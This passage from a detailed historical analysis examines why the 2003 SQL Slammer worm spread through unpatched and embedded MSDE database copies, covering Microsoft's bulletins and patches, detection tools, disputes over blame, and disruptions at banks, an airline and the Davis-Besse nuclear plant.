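Several things could explain what he saw without contradicting Microsoft. Some of the applications may have contained the older, unaffected MSDE 1.0. Others may have come with an engine that nobody had installed or started, as could happen with Office XP. UDP port scans are also unreliable, because a program can listen on a port without answering the scanner.

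Several applications on one machine could also share a single listener. According to Microsoft's *The UDP listener for multiple named instances may not be able to service requests*, the first instance to start took over port 1434 and answered for the rest. In its July 2002 bulletin, Microsoft told administrators to check the patched file in each instance's folder, so each copy needed its own patch. An owner who patched the SQL Server they knew about could still have a vulnerable machine if a hidden, unpatched copy started first.

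In the same bulletin, Microsoft advised companies to block port 1434 at the firewall unless they offered several instances of SQL Server to the internet. Blocking the port stopped the worm's packets from entering the network, so it protected hidden copies of SQL Server from outside attack even if nobody knew they were there. It could not protect them from an infected machine on the same network.

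Weaver and colleagues concluded that packets from outside had infected most of the early victims, and that too many firewalls had let them through. They thought attacks from inside a network took longer, because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator meant that many infected machines would never scan their own network and the others would probably need several minutes to hit it.

After the outbreak, Microsoft used Service Pack 3a to turn off network connections by default in new installations of MSDE 2000. With those connections off, the engine no longer used port 1434, according to Microsoft. An embedded copy that served only its own application could then run without accepting messages from other computers.

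### Why a restart was not enough

Slammer existed only in the memory of the running database service, so restarting the computer removed it. But the flawed database program was still on the disk, and Windows loaded it again if the service was set to start automatically. At the peak of 55 million packets a second, each address on the internet received one about every 78 seconds on average, so an unpatched machine without a firewall could easily catch the worm again within a few minutes.

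The official instructions accounted for this. Microsoft's *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm* told administrators to stop the SQL Server service from starting automatically, restart the computer, install the update and only then turn automatic start back on. *W32/SQLSlammer* (2003), a US government page, recommended unplugging the network cable until the patch was in place. Both procedures depended on the person at the machine knowing that it had the engine. Someone who did not know this might restart a slow computer, find that it worked again and think the problem was over.

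Many vulnerable machines were off when the outbreak began, because it was the weekend. Ray reported further infections during the following week as people turned these machines on. F-Secure observed a second large peak in network load on Monday when European offices opened, and a smaller one when the working day began in the United States. Ordinary Monday traffic may have contributed to these peaks. Computers that people turn off for the weekend are more likely to be desktops than production servers, and MSDE was made for desktops.

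Code Red had left clearer evidence of the same kind. Moore, Shannon and claffy found that the number of infected machines rose sharply around eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Companies don't usually turn off a working web server at night. The researchers suspected that the machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server, and they questioned the wisdom of turning on such software without telling the user. They published this in November 2002, about two months before Slammer.

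### Why filtering came too late

Many network operators began blocking port 1434 within an hour of the outbreak, though Weaver and colleagues put the substantial response at two or three hours after the worm began spreading. The filters quickly reduced the traffic, and they were easy to apply because little else on the internet used that port. If the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

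By then the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable hosts, so Moore and colleagues concluded that filtering did nothing to limit its spread. This is slightly too strong, since the filters must have protected some of the machines that people turned on later that weekend or on Monday. For machines that were already on, only a filter in place before the outbreak could have prevented infection from outside.

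Faster human reactions would have made little difference. In simulations of worms like Code Red, *Internet Quarantine* found that a successful defence would have to react automatically within minutes and block nearly every path across the internet. For Slammer, Weaver and colleagues estimated that a defence would have had between thirty seconds and one minute to react.

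## Why the patch did not reach the embedded copies

Slammer spread so fast that a patch could protect a machine only if someone had installed it before the outbreak. The owner of an embedded copy had to hear about the patch, find the copy, and install the right files without breaking the product. People had trouble at each step, and some who knew about the engine still could not fix it.

### A bulletin for people "using" SQL Server

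Microsoft addressed its July 2002 bulletin to system administrators "using" SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000. That technically included anyone who ran a product with the engine inside, but a person who thought of that product as a backup tool or an accounting package would not have recognised the description. The bulletin described MSDE as part of several Microsoft products, such as Visual Studio, but did not mention that other companies shipped it too.

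The severity ratings may have misled people who did know. Microsoft rated the overflow "Critical" for internet and internal network servers but "None" for client systems, the machines people work at. It based these ratings on how customers typically deployed the software. But MSDE often ran on desktops, which the worm infected as easily as servers. An administrator short of time could reasonably have patched the servers and left the desktops alone.

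The first version of the bulletin did not name MSDE. Microsoft's *Cumulative Patch for SQL Server 2000 Service Pack 2* (2002), e-mailed the same day, made the omission look deliberate because its heading listed both SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000. Anyone who compared the two would have concluded that MSDE had the faults that the cumulative patch fixed but not the flaw in the Resolution Service.

Microsoft's later bulletins named MSDE, and their patches included the same fix, but the bulletins announced other flaws. Microsoft (2002) rated the August bulletin only moderate. Bulletin MS02-061, published on 16 October (Microsoft, 2002), described a flaw in web tasks, a feature that turns database query results into web pages. An attacker could exploit it only with a login and on a server that already had web tasks. The bulletin called the patch cumulative, but a reader who had no web tasks could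 easily have missed that it also closed a hole that attackers could exploit without a login.

There were also many bulletins to read. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Issues 3 Patches 1 Fixes Critical SQL Flaw* (2002) counted this as Microsoft's 61st of the year, already one more than in all of 2001.

### What the checking tools could find

If a program could find the unpatched copy, owners would not have needed to know about the engine. Microsoft offered two programs, the Microsoft Baseline Security Analyzer (MBSA) and HFNetChk, that compared the files on a computer with a list of patches and reported any missing patches.

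Both tools failed to detect the missing patch in the months after its release in July 2002, according to *A response to Bruce Schneier on MS patch management and Sapphire* (Coombs, 2003), a letter that Coombs later posted to Bugtraq. The tools relied on a file called mssecure.xml, which people compiled by hand. Coombs says Microsoft's version of the file had no information about the vulnerable part of SQL Server until a couple of weeks before the outbreak.

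Shavlik Technologies, which had developed the tools for Microsoft, published its own version of the file, and that version had contained the entry for months. HFNetChk used Shavlik's file by default if an administrator had downloaded the latest release from Shavlik, and Microsoft's file if the program came from Microsoft. Two administrators could therefore run what seemed to be the same tool on identical machines and get different results.

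Coombs also complained that MBSA checked only for "baseline" security updates by default, and that Windows Update, the website Microsoft recommended for keeping computers up to date, neither supplied nor checked for SQL Server patches.

Microsoft's documents support much of this. The *White Paper* on MBSA 1.2 (January 2004) explains that the tool used mssecure.xml to work out which updates a computer lacked. According to *Service Packs and Security Updates*, the help text for that version, a default scan reported only updates marked as critical in Windows Update. In the July bulletin, Microsoft directed readers to Windows Update only for "consumer platforms".

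It is unclear from the documents whether the entry was missing in 2002. A Microsoft support article lists the bulletins that later versions of MBSA could not check properly. The list includes three bulletins for SQL Server 2000, but not the July bulletin or MS02-061. This is compatible with Coombs's account, since he wrote that Microsoft had added the entry by the time of the outbreak. His claim about the file is specific enough to be credible, but it rests on his word.

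Coombs exaggerated in places. He wrote that Microsoft had designed MBSA to avoid scanning for SQL Server vulnerabilities, but *Microsoft Baseline Security Analyzer*, a July 2002 SQLServerCentral review by the database administrator Steve Jones, describes a check for SQL Server patches. Coombs also concluded that none of Microsoft's tools could have helped administrators avoid the worm, but by his own account, people who ran Microsoft's HFNetChk in January had about two weeks' warning.

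Jones was responsible for 16 production servers and several others. He had turned to MBSA because he was new in his job and had no list of their versions that he trusted. The colleagues who ran the company's computer management system could not tell him which SQL Server patches he had. An administrator who had this much trouble with servers he knew about was unlikely to have a good record of the database engines inside other products.

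### Seven releases in six months

Someone who had found a vulnerable copy then had to choose among several overlapping repairs.

| Date | Release | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2002 | MS02-039, the patch for the Resolution Service | Needed Service Pack 2 |
| 14 August 2002 | MS02-043, a cumulative patch | Announced for other faults |
| 2 October 2002 | MS02-056, a cumulative patch | Out of date after two weeks |
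| 16 October 2002 | MS02-061, a cumulative patch | Needed Service Pack 2 and could disturb the server |
| 30 October 2002 | Hotfix 317748, to stop the disturbance | Could undo the security patch |
| January 2003 | Service Pack 3 | Days old when the worm struck |
| 26 January 2003 | MS02-061 again, with an installer | Still needed Service Pack 2 |

Before the outbreak, administrators had to copy the patched files into the right folders by hand. SQLServerCentral's *Who's to Blame for the SQL Slammer Virus?* described this as bearable for a few servers but a "logistical nightmare" for dozens or hundreds of machines with MSDE. Don Medal, a network engineer at the University of Minnesota's Crookston campus, told eWeek that his staff had not applied the patch mainly because installing it was so laborious.

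The October patch also caused a problem for programs that repeatedly connect to the database and disconnect, because each cycle could use up resources that the patched server never released. On 30 October, Microsoft told customers that they also needed a hotfix, a small repair for this one problem. When they installed it on a server that already had the security patch, a dialog box asked whether to overwrite existing files. They had to answer "No", because answering "Yes" could replace the patched files and make the server vulnerable again.

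Microsoft advised people to install the hotfix first and the security patch afterwards, which was little help to anyone who had already installed the patch in July. It added this advice to the July bulletin only on 31 January 2003, six days after the outbreak. Microsoft made no change concerning the hotfix to MS02-061 until 26 January, according to that bulletin's revision history.

Some organisations may have patched and still been vulnerable. In American Banker's *B of A*, a Bank of America spokeswoman said the bank had applied patches in July and October, but that they "didn't work", or that it might have missed some servers. An overwritten file would explain why the patches didn't work. Her statement is too vague to show which happened, but missing a server was an easier mistake to make.

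Administrators also had reason to wait before installing the original October patch. They could not uninstall it, so if it broke an application, they had no simple way to undo the change.

### Was there a patch for MSDE?

First Data, a payments company that the worm disrupted, said it could not have protected its workstations in time. Its spokeswoman, Nancy Etheredge, told American Banker that the company had patched most of its SQL servers but that "no patch was available for workstations/PCs running MSDE until early Sunday morning" (26 January).

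Microsoft's July 2002 patch already protected MSDE 2000 against the worm, as the company later confirmed, and Microsoft had listed MSDE 2000 as affected since 25 July 2002. The release that Sunday was the October patch with an installer. AusCERT's *ESB-2003.0056* (2003), relaying Microsoft's announcement, states that the installer and the hotfix were the only changes.

The new package still required Service Pack 2, so it worked on no more versions of the engine than the old one. First Data's copies were therefore probably not too old for the earlier patch. The company may have relied on the July e-mail that left out MSDE, or it may have considered the installer the first patch it could realistically use on many workstations. Etheredge also dated the server patch to June rather than July, so she may not have had the details at hand.

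But some owners of embedded copies had no patch they could install. Kaseya's product contained the first release of MSDE 2000, which could not accept the July patch until someone upgraded it to Service Pack 2. Whether the owner could upgrade it depended on how the product vendor had installed the engine.

Microsoft's setup program for MSDE came with 16 numbered installation files, one for each possible instance on a computer. The Service Pack 2 download worked only on copies installed from the file numbered 1, according to *INF*, a Microsoft support article. Anyone whose copy came from one of the other 15 files had to order a CD-ROM. Microsoft said it intended the MSDE service packs for developers and told people who ran a product containing the engine to contact their software provider.

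If the vendor had used merge modules to install the engine, the download and the CD-ROM were not enough, and Microsoft told owners to get a patch file from the vendor. To find out which kind of copy they had, owners had to look up a product code in the Windows registry and compare it with a list in another support article. They also had to find out the engine's language, because each service pack came in separate language versions.

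A developer whose company shipped MSDE this way described what happened in the forum thread *MSDE and Service Pack 3*. Many customers had downloaded Service Pack 3 themselves to catch up on security fixes. The service pack did not detect the company's copy of the engine, so it installed a new one beside it and left the customers with "a false sense of security". The developer spent more than an hour on the phone with Microsoft support finding out why.

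The same developer reported that Microsoft's security updates, unlike the service pack, did work on these copies. This seems to contradict Microsoft's *Using SQL Server Desktop Engine Merge Modules*, which states that only the application's vendor could supply a patch for them. A service pack probably checked the product code before running, while a security patch simply replaced files. The following table assumes this.

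| How the vendor installed the engine, and its version | July and October 2002 patches | Service Pack 3 from Microsoft | SQL Critical Update, version 3.0 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's setup program, Service Pack 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's setup program, older version | Only after Service Pack 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Merge modules, Service Pack 2 | Probably | No, only through the vendor | Yes |
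| Merge modules, older version | Only after the vendor supplied Service Pack 2 | No, only through the vendor | Yes |

Owners in the last row had nothing to install unless their vendor had prepared a service pack, even if they had read every bulletin and knew exactly where the engine was. Without one, they could only block the port, stop the engine or disconnect the computer. Nobody knows how many copies were in this position. After the outbreak, Microsoft released SQL Critical Update, a repair tool that removed the dependence on the vendor.

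Even some of Microsoft's own products needed special treatment. Application Center 2000, for example, required its own version of Service Pack 2. On 27 January 2003, two days after the outbreak, Microsoft added download locations for the MSDE service packs to its October bulletin.

### MAS 500 and the new service pack

Service Pack 3 contained the fix and had a proper installer, so it seemed to resolve this confusion. According to Berinato, Microsoft insisted during the outbreak that it would protect applications with MSDE. But the service pack was only days old, and companies normally took more than a week to introduce one because it combined hundreds of changes and they had to test their applications with it.

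Russ Cooper of TruSecure soon learned that Best Software's accounting program, MAS 500, would not run with the service pack. Customers who had installed the pack to protect themselves from Slammer could no longer use the program, and Berinato wrote that they had to reformat their machines and start again. He did not report how many customers this affected or how long Best Software took to solve the problem.

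An owner could plausibly have had to start again. Microsoft wrote in its instructions for the revised Service Pack 3a that it was hard to remove. The owner had to uninstall the database engine, reinstall it, reapply any earlier service pack and patches, and restore the system databases from backups made just before the upgrade. A small company that had installed the service pack in a hurry might not have had those backups.

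MAS 500 customers could have avoided the problem by asking Best Software before they upgraded, as Microsoft's support article recommended. But they would have had to leave the engine unpatched until Best Software answered, unless their copy already had Service Pack 2 and could accept the smaller October patch. An accounting department had good reason to worry more about losing its accounts than about a worm that destroyed no data.

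Other customers had trouble with Service Pack 3. Directions on Microsoft's *SQL Server Updated Against Slammer* (2003) reported failed installations and a memory leak that affected some queries. Administrators therefore had reason to want to test the service pack before using it.

### The dispute over blame

Glass's *Microsoft Blames Virus Spread on Failure to Patch* (2003) reported that Microsoft blamed the worm's spread on administrators who had not patched. Many people in the industry agreed. Network Computing's *SQL Sapphire* (2003) told readers to stop blaming Microsoft for everything and take some responsibility.

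SQLServerCentral made the best case against the administrators in an article that placed most of the blame on them and on the people who ran firewalls, because either group could have stopped the worm. Patching required someone to find each copy, but blocking port 1434 at the firewall did not. Administrators could also have looked for unknown copies by scanning all of a company's network addresses for SQL Server every month, as the article recommended. The article's author regularly telephoned colleagues to ask why they had SQL Server on their computers.

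The same article contains evidence against its conclusion. Most of the users its author had asked to upgrade MSDE did not know they had it. A firewall could not protect a company from a laptop that was infected at an employee's home and brought back to the office on Monday. A small business might have no administrator to run a monthly scan.

Brian Moran, a columnist for SQL Server professionals, first wrote that administrators should be ashamed of themselves. Within a week, after readers described the obstacles they faced, he admitted in *SQL Server DBAs Deserve an Apology* (Moran, 2003) that he had "grossly oversimplified the problem". The following week, *Getting to the Root of Slammer* (Moran, 2003) discussed what Microsoft could do to prevent a repetition.

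Microsoft's critics did not dispute that it had published a patch in good time, but they argued that publishing one was only a small part of the work. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Killing Slammer Is Not Enough* (2003), Howes of Opsware, which sold server management software, said vendors thought their responsibility ended with publication. The hard part, he said, was testing a patch, distributing it, persuading people to install it and "even knowing which machines to patch in the first place". Howes had a commercial interest in saying this, but the history of the patch supports him. The worm infected computers at Microsoft itself. Microsoft had also licensed other companies to distribute MSDE, and then offered a patch that required a service pack many of those companies' customers could not install themselves.

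Andy Oram, an editor at the publisher O'Reilly whom Glass cited, made a weaker criticism. He argued that large patches often left systems unreliable or unusable, so people avoided even the necessary ones. The October patch and Service Pack 3 support him, but ITPro Today's *Learning from SQL Slammer* (2003) pointed out that an administrator who feared the patch could still have blocked the port. The article added that a difficult patch was no excuse for not installing it.

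Critics could blame the product vendors because only they knew for certain which of their products contained the engine. Vendors that had used merge modules also had to build a patch file for each service pack and send it to every customer. BindView said it gave customers a detection tool about a day after the announcement, which suggests that a prompt warning was feasible. Vendors could answer that Microsoft had supplied the merge modules and initially left MSDE out of its warning. By Service Pack 3, Microsoft was listing the disadvantages of merge modules in its documentation and including them only for existing applications, but vendors had already shipped the products.

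Administrators deserve most of the blame for ordinary database servers they had installed themselves and left open to the internet for six months. For hidden copies, they can be blamed only for what they let through the firewall. The vendor could have told the owner about the engine, and Microsoft could have made a patch that worked on every copy, as it did a few weeks after the outbreak.

### Repairs that someone had to look for

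Microsoft released SQL Scan on 29 January 2003, according to Neowin's *SQL Server 2000 Security Tools* (2003). It searched a single computer, a Windows domain (a group of computers under common administration) or a range of network addresses for vulnerable copies of the engine, and tried to shut them down. Two other tools worked only on the computer where they were run. SQL Check found and disabled vulnerable copies, and SQL Critical Update repaired them.

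An administrator could use SQL Scan to find hidden copies of MSDE across a company without a list of the products that contained it. But according to Microsoft's *Overview of Version 3.0 of the SQL Server 2000 Security Tools*, it did not find copies on Windows 98, Windows ME or the home edition of Windows XP, and only a domain administrator could use it to scan remote machines. SQL Check covered Windows 98 and ME, but someone had to run it on each computer. The original tools also wrongly reported machines with the July patch as vulnerable.

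SQL Critical Update repaired copies of MSDE 2000 regardless of their service pack or how the vendor had installed them, but only if the tool and the copy were in the same language. Product manager Sheryl Tullis told eWeek that Microsoft aimed the tool's third version at small businesses and at people who had MSDE but were not database administrators. These people still had to learn that they needed it, and someone who had never heard of MSDE was unlikely to download a program with SQL in its name.

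Microsoft also tried to reach owners through vendors. In a message to its technology partners, it pointed to guidance for vendors that shipped MSDE. In the Service Pack 3a instructions, it told developers to distribute the new version and to have new products run Microsoft's setup program instead of using merge modules. Owners could then apply later service packs without waiting for the vendor.

Some vendors left the patching to their customers. Aurea's *Installing Service Pack 3a for MSDE* preserves the instructions of Lyris Technologies, which made mailing-list software. Customers had to shut down the software and the database engine, back up the database, download the service pack and type a long command. The process was awkward, but customers learned from the instructions that they had MSDE and how to patch it.

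### Changes that worked without the owner

Service Pack 3 had already let people installing MSDE turn off its network connections. Service Pack 3a turned them off by default, which protected new copies even if nobody in the office knew about them. Microsoft's *How to obtain the latest SQL Server 2000 service pack* gives the release date of Service Pack 3a as 19 May 2003, although Directions on Microsoft had described it a month earlier.

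The default did not apply to copies already in use. According to Microsoft, an old copy upgraded to Service Pack 3a kept its existing network settings. The patch protected it from Slammer, but it could still be listening for messages from other computers when someone found the next flaw.

Microsoft kept the safer default in SQL Server 2005 Express Edition, the free successor to MSDE. *SQL Server 2005 Express Edition Overview* (George, 2005) confirms that only programs on the same computer could connect to it unless someone turned on network access. Port 1434 was now handled by a separate service, SQL Browser, which was also off by default. Vendors could turn on network access in their setup programs, so the protection depended on them. George also warned that copies of SQL Server 2000 from before Service Pack 3 might not release port 1434 to the new service. He evidently expected some customers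 to still have such copies nearly three years after the worm.

Closing the port made a hidden copy less dangerous but did not fix its flaws. In *Keeping Express up to Date*, a post by the SQL Express team, Microsoft announced that its automatic update service would find and update every copy of Express on a computer, starting with Service Pack 2 for SQL Server 2005. If the computer's settings allowed it, the service could also deliver critical updates automatically, so neither the owner nor the product vendor would have to know about a new flaw or act on it.

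Automatic updates made the compatibility problem more urgent for vendors, because an update could now reach customers before the vendor had tested it. Microsoft asked developers to try each service pack in advance and report anything that broke. If a vendor did not, its program could stop working, as MAS 500 had, after an update to a component its customers did not know they had.

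## Which disruptions came from copies the owners did not know about

According to a popular account of Slammer, cash machines, an airline and a nuclear power plant failed because their owners did not know they were running SQL Server. This explains an organisation's failure only if the worm infected a machine there, that machine's copy of SQL Server came inside another product, and the owner did not know about it. Slammer could also disrupt an organisation without infecting it, by filling shared network connections with its packets.

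Most of the evidence about individual organisations comes from what their spokespeople told journalists in the following days. They usually described what had stopped working but not which program the worm had infected.

### Three organisations that named MSDE

The case at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, comes closest to the popular account. Berinato wrote that MSDE caused an infection there even though the hospital had patched the SQL Servers on its network. A year after the outbreak, John Halamka, chief information officer of the CareGroup health system, told IT World Canada that the infected machines were desktop computers in the research wing. Their traffic slowed the whole hospital network and interrupted the systems doctors and nurses used to track patients.

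The two reports are consistent, since MSDE was made for desktops. Someone had patched the servers but not the desktops, as one would expect if nobody knew that the desktops contained the engine. But neither report confirms that nobody knew, and the administrators may have known about some of these copies and failed to patch them in time.

The hospital later began decrypting and inspecting traffic from its virtual private network, the encrypted connection people use to work remotely, before letting it through the firewall. This suggests that the administrators suspected the worm had come in that way, although Halamka did not say so.

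FleetBank had a milder version of the same problem. Eric Hacker, a security architect at the bank, told IT World Canada that the worm had infected machines running products that used MSDE, including antivirus software. The infected machines took down small parts of the bank's network on 25 January, but customers were unaffected. The copies of MSDE were certainly embedded, but it is less clear whether the bank knew about them before that day, because Hacker was speaking a year later, when anyone in that job would have known what MSDE was.

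The payments company First Data was unusual in naming MSDE within days. It believed unpatched MSDE on its workstations and PCs had caused its problems. American Banker described MSDE as a program that helped those machines work with SQL Server 2000. If First Data's staff had installed it for that purpose, the copies were not hidden and may not have come inside another company's product.

First Data's trouble probably spread to at least one of its clients. Bank One, a Chicago bank, said its own systems worked fine because it had applied the patches as they came out. But its credit card customers could not view their accounts online for part of Saturday, and Bank One outsourced its card processing to First Data. First Data said it could not confirm any specific difficulty with online statements for any client. If First Data's trouble was the cause, Bank One's customers lost a service because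 of MSDE on another company's computers, even though the bank had patched its own.

### Bank of America's cash machines

Bank of America said on Saturday that most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of the day (Krebs, 2003, *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks*). American Banker reported that the worm also knocked out the bank's online banking and customer call centres for most of Saturday, and that the bank appeared to be the worst-hit US banking company.

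The bank's spokeswoman blamed the failure on patches that had not worked or servers that the bank had missed. Her explanation only makes sense if the worm had infected machines inside the bank, because a patch does nothing against congestion elsewhere. An unnamed source instead told the Washington Post that the cash machines sent encrypted data over the internet, and that transactions failed when that traffic became very slow.

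In *Banc of America Article*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Rowland (2003) suggested that the bank might have turned the cash machines off deliberately. Rowland recalled that a machine that could not reach the bank might still approve a withdrawal within the customer's normal limit. With many checks failing at once, customers could have overdrawn their accounts. This was a guess by someone outside the bank, but it would explain why the Post wrote that the machines "had to be shut down".

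Both explanations could be true. An infected server inside the bank would have flooded its connections with packets and cut off the cash machines, whether or not they contained the engine. The length of the outage also points to a problem inside the bank. Internet providers had filtered much of the worm's traffic within about three hours, but the bank's systems were down for most of the day. Average packet loss on the internet peaked at 20 percent, according to a monitoring firm that Krebs quoted. That was enough to make connections very slow, but it does not easily explain why one bank lost its cash machines, website and call centres while Bank One kept working.

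This does not show that the bank had a hidden copy. A server the bank "missed" might have been running an engine nobody knew about, or it might have been an ordinary database server that someone overlooked. The spokeswoman mentioned only SQL Server 2000, not MSDE.

AP reported that customers of some large Canadian banks also had trouble withdrawing money. The White House and Canadian defence officials were investigating how the worm could have affected cash machine networks, which should have been immune to ordinary internet outages. AP did not name the banks or say whether the worm had infected any of their computers.

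### Continental Airlines and the emergency call centre

Continental Airlines had to delay and cancel flights. Its spokesman, Jeff Awalt, told Krebs that the worm had overwhelmed the online ticketing systems and the electronic kiosks where travellers checked in. The airline restored both by mid-afternoon on Saturday, but its website was down for most of Sunday, and people who phoned for reservations waited more than 140 minutes.

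Awalt did not name an infected program. "Overwhelmed" suggests too much traffic, but that traffic could have come from the internet or from infected machines inside the airline. The Sunday outage is hard to attribute to internet congestion, because the security company Symantec reported that the worm's traffic had dropped by nearly 90 percent by then. Continental may have had infected servers, or it may have kept the website offline while staff checked and patched it. There is no evidence that the airline ran the engine without knowing it.

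Even less is known about the emergency call centre outside Seattle. AP reported that dispatchers used paper and pencil for hours after the worm disrupted the centre, which served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments. Their computers had evidently become unusable, but AP did not say whether the worm had infected them or only clogged the network they depended on. The centre could well have bought a dispatch program with MSDE inside, but no source says that it did.

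Other organisations reported failures in equally general terms. American Express confirmed that customers could not reach its website during parts of the weekend. Countrywide Financial, the largest American home lender, closed its website for most of Monday and expected to finish repairing its computers early on Tuesday. The repairs suggest that the worm had infected Countrywide's own machines, since slow traffic alone would have left little to repair. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution delayed the first edition of its Sunday paper because of network problems.

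The North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, reported that the worm had blocked commands used to operate some power utilities but had caused no power cuts, according to CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*.

Howard Schmidt, a cybersecurity adviser to President Bush, called the disruptions "collateral damage". That is a fair description where an organisation lost its connections because of infected machines elsewhere, but two days after the outbreak it was too early to know how many of the disruptions had that cause.

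### Infected servers that administrators knew about

The worm infected Microsoft even though the company had the engine's source code, the patch and the list of affected products. InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003) carried a report, based on internal e-mails, that Microsoft had not installed the fix on many of its own servers. Its spokesman, Rick Miller, acknowledged that administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have". Administrators can only put off patching servers they know about, so this was ordinary neglect. Miller would not say how many computers the worm had affected, but said that the servers from which customers downloaded the patch were safe.

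The worm infected desktop machines at Microsoft too, and some of those may have had embedded copies. In explaining how Microsoft's campus could have been infected, SQLServerCentral said that most of the unexpected vulnerable machines were servers, laptops and PCs running MSDE. It gave no numbers, and may have been describing companies in general rather than Microsoft.

Two administrators described outbreaks at their own companies in papers for the same security qualification Ray was taking. They were franker than the spokespeople, perhaps because they did not name their employers.

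At the first company, the worm's traffic overloaded the core of the private network. Hayden (2003), in *SQL Slammer Worm*, wrote that the firewall already dropped packets to port 1434, but that the company had other connections to the outside. The routers on its links to business partners mostly checked source and destination addresses but not ports, and a few had no filter because of configuration errors. Employees who dialled in had unrestricted access.

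The worm infected the company's SQL Servers and some client machines. All of the infected client machines had SQL Server 2000 or its management tools, and most were laptops belonging to the SQL Server administrators, who knew the database better than anyone else at the company. The company found no infections on PCs with MSDE 2000.

Hayden's explanation was that the Resolution Service was not running on the PCs with MSDE. Like the applications in Lister's scan, the PCs may have had the older MSDE 1.0 or an engine that nobody had started. Whatever the reason, a company could have many embedded copies and still lose its network to servers it had installed deliberately.

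The second company caught the worm on Sunday, a day after news of it had spread. Hally (2003), in *Back-Door'ed by the Slammer*, wrote that the company's border routers were blocking the worm's packets and that staff saw none further inside, so they concluded that their defences were good enough. But the worm had infected a development server at the corporate headquarters, which had a link into the company's network, used mainly for payroll and personnel matters. A badly configured router let the worm's packets through. The 56-kilobit-per-second link could carry only about 16 of these packets each second, but a single packet could infect a server.

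The servers Slammer infected held the database for the company's customer applications, so the staff knew what those servers were. Hally blamed the infection on incomplete patching and on monitoring only the connections to the internet.

### The worm at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, owned by the utility FirstEnergy, had the same kind of connection. The fullest account of what happened there is in the notice that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sent to plant operators on 29 August 2003.

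The plant's network was linked to FirstEnergy's corporate network. A firewall between the corporate network and the outside world blocked port 1434, so it would have stopped the worm. But one of the company's consultants supplied an application that ran on a server and had a T1 line, a leased high-speed connection, into the corporate network. The line joined the network behind the firewall, so its traffic bypassed the firewall. Plant staff believed that the firewall protected their network, according to OODA Loop (2003), which relayed the first press report of the incident, by SecurityFocus.

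The worm infected a server at the consultant's company and travelled down the T1 line to FirstEnergy's corporate network, where it infected any vulnerable server with port 1434 open. It then reached the plant's network (Poulsen, 2003, *US warns nuke plants of worm threat*). A T1 line carries only about 1.5 megabits a second, so the overload that followed probably came mostly from infected machines inside FirstEnergy.

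The plant's computers slowed down on the morning of 25 January. By 4:50 p.m., more than 16 hours after the outbreak began, the traffic had disabled the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the plant's most important measurements. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. the plant process computer was also unavailable, and it stayed that way for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The notice attributes both failures to the overloaded network, which prevented the computers from communicating with each other. It does not say that the worm infected either system.

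The failures put no one in danger. The reactor was offline and contained no fuel. It had been shut down since February 2002, when workers discovered a hole about six inches by five in the reactor head. The safety display had an analogue backup, which the worm could not affect, and the plant's control and protection functions kept working. The NRC accepted that the losses had burdened the operators but did not consider the event significant.

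FirstEnergy's staff shut down the infected server to clear the worm, disconnected it from the plant's network, installed the patch and connected it again.

The NRC named two main causes: the T1 line behind the firewall and the fact that the plant's computer engineers did not know about the patch. It did not say that the engineers were unaware of the server, as they would have to be for the popular account to be true, and it did not mention MSDE. The consultant's application might have included an embedded copy, since such copies typically arrived with vendors' applications, but the NRC did not specify which database the application used or whether the worm infected the server it ran on.

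FirstEnergy's response suggests that the company did not think it had a hidden copy. It required staff to document all external connections, installed the patch, put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, began filtering the data that entered the plant network, and set up a process for reviewing patches for the systems its engineers supported. The notice does not mention a search for other database servers, which would have been an obvious next step if the engineers had been surprised to find one at the plant.

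FirstEnergy had also been warned about the line. According to a timeline in Nextgov's *Safe from a cyberattack?* (2005), the commission issued an advisory about networking equipment on 15 February 2002 and an order for security improvements ten days later. The notice says that a security order that month alerted operators to external connections that bypassed their defences. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Poulsen wrote that these engineers were responsible for the T1 line, but the notice does not say who was.

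### Markey's objections

The incident became public in August 2003. On 22 August, Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, sent the commission a list of questions, and its chairman, Nils Diaz, replied on 2 October. Markey wrote again on 20 October. His second letter, *Infection of the Davis Besse Nuclear Plant by the "Slammer" Worm* (Markey, 2003), quotes the reply and disputes it point by point.

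Diaz had written that neither system affected the plant's safety and that both only helped operators to monitor the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken the same position in a press release, *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003), and added that its rules required safety systems to be isolated from other systems or able only to send data to them. Markey found this very surprising. He asked whether the industry had not introduced the safety display as a direct result of the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when monitoring equipment failed, and whether the display did not send critical measurements to the commission's operations centre in real time. He also asked why the plant ran these systems at all if monitoring had nothing to do with safety.

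The commission was using "safety" in a technical sense. Its spokesman Matthew Chiramal told CBS News that operators used the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that the systems were not formally safety equipment. Because they could not shut down or cool the reactor, they did not have to meet the standards for equipment that can. But losing the main display during an accident makes the operators' job harder, even with an analogue backup, so Markey had a reasonable point if "safety" is taken in its ordinary sense.

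Diaz also pointed out that the reactor had contained no fuel. Markey replied that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He asked what would have happened in a running plant and whether anyone had analysed the worst case. He also asked whether staff could have shut down the infected server, which they had to do to remove the worm, without first shutting down the reactor.

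Markey went too far when he accused FirstEnergy's IT staff of falsely claiming to have dealt with the T1 line. The notice says only that the staff had addressed the order and had not told the engineers about it. They may have missed this line, or known about it and expected someone else to act.

Markey and the commission also disagreed about the delay. The notice appeared seven months after the infection and one week after Markey's first letter, and he asked whether it would ever have appeared without him. It probably would have, because dates on the notice show that a technical editor had handled it by 19 August, three days before he wrote. However, SecurityFocus was working on its story at about that time, and its enquiries may have sped up the notice.

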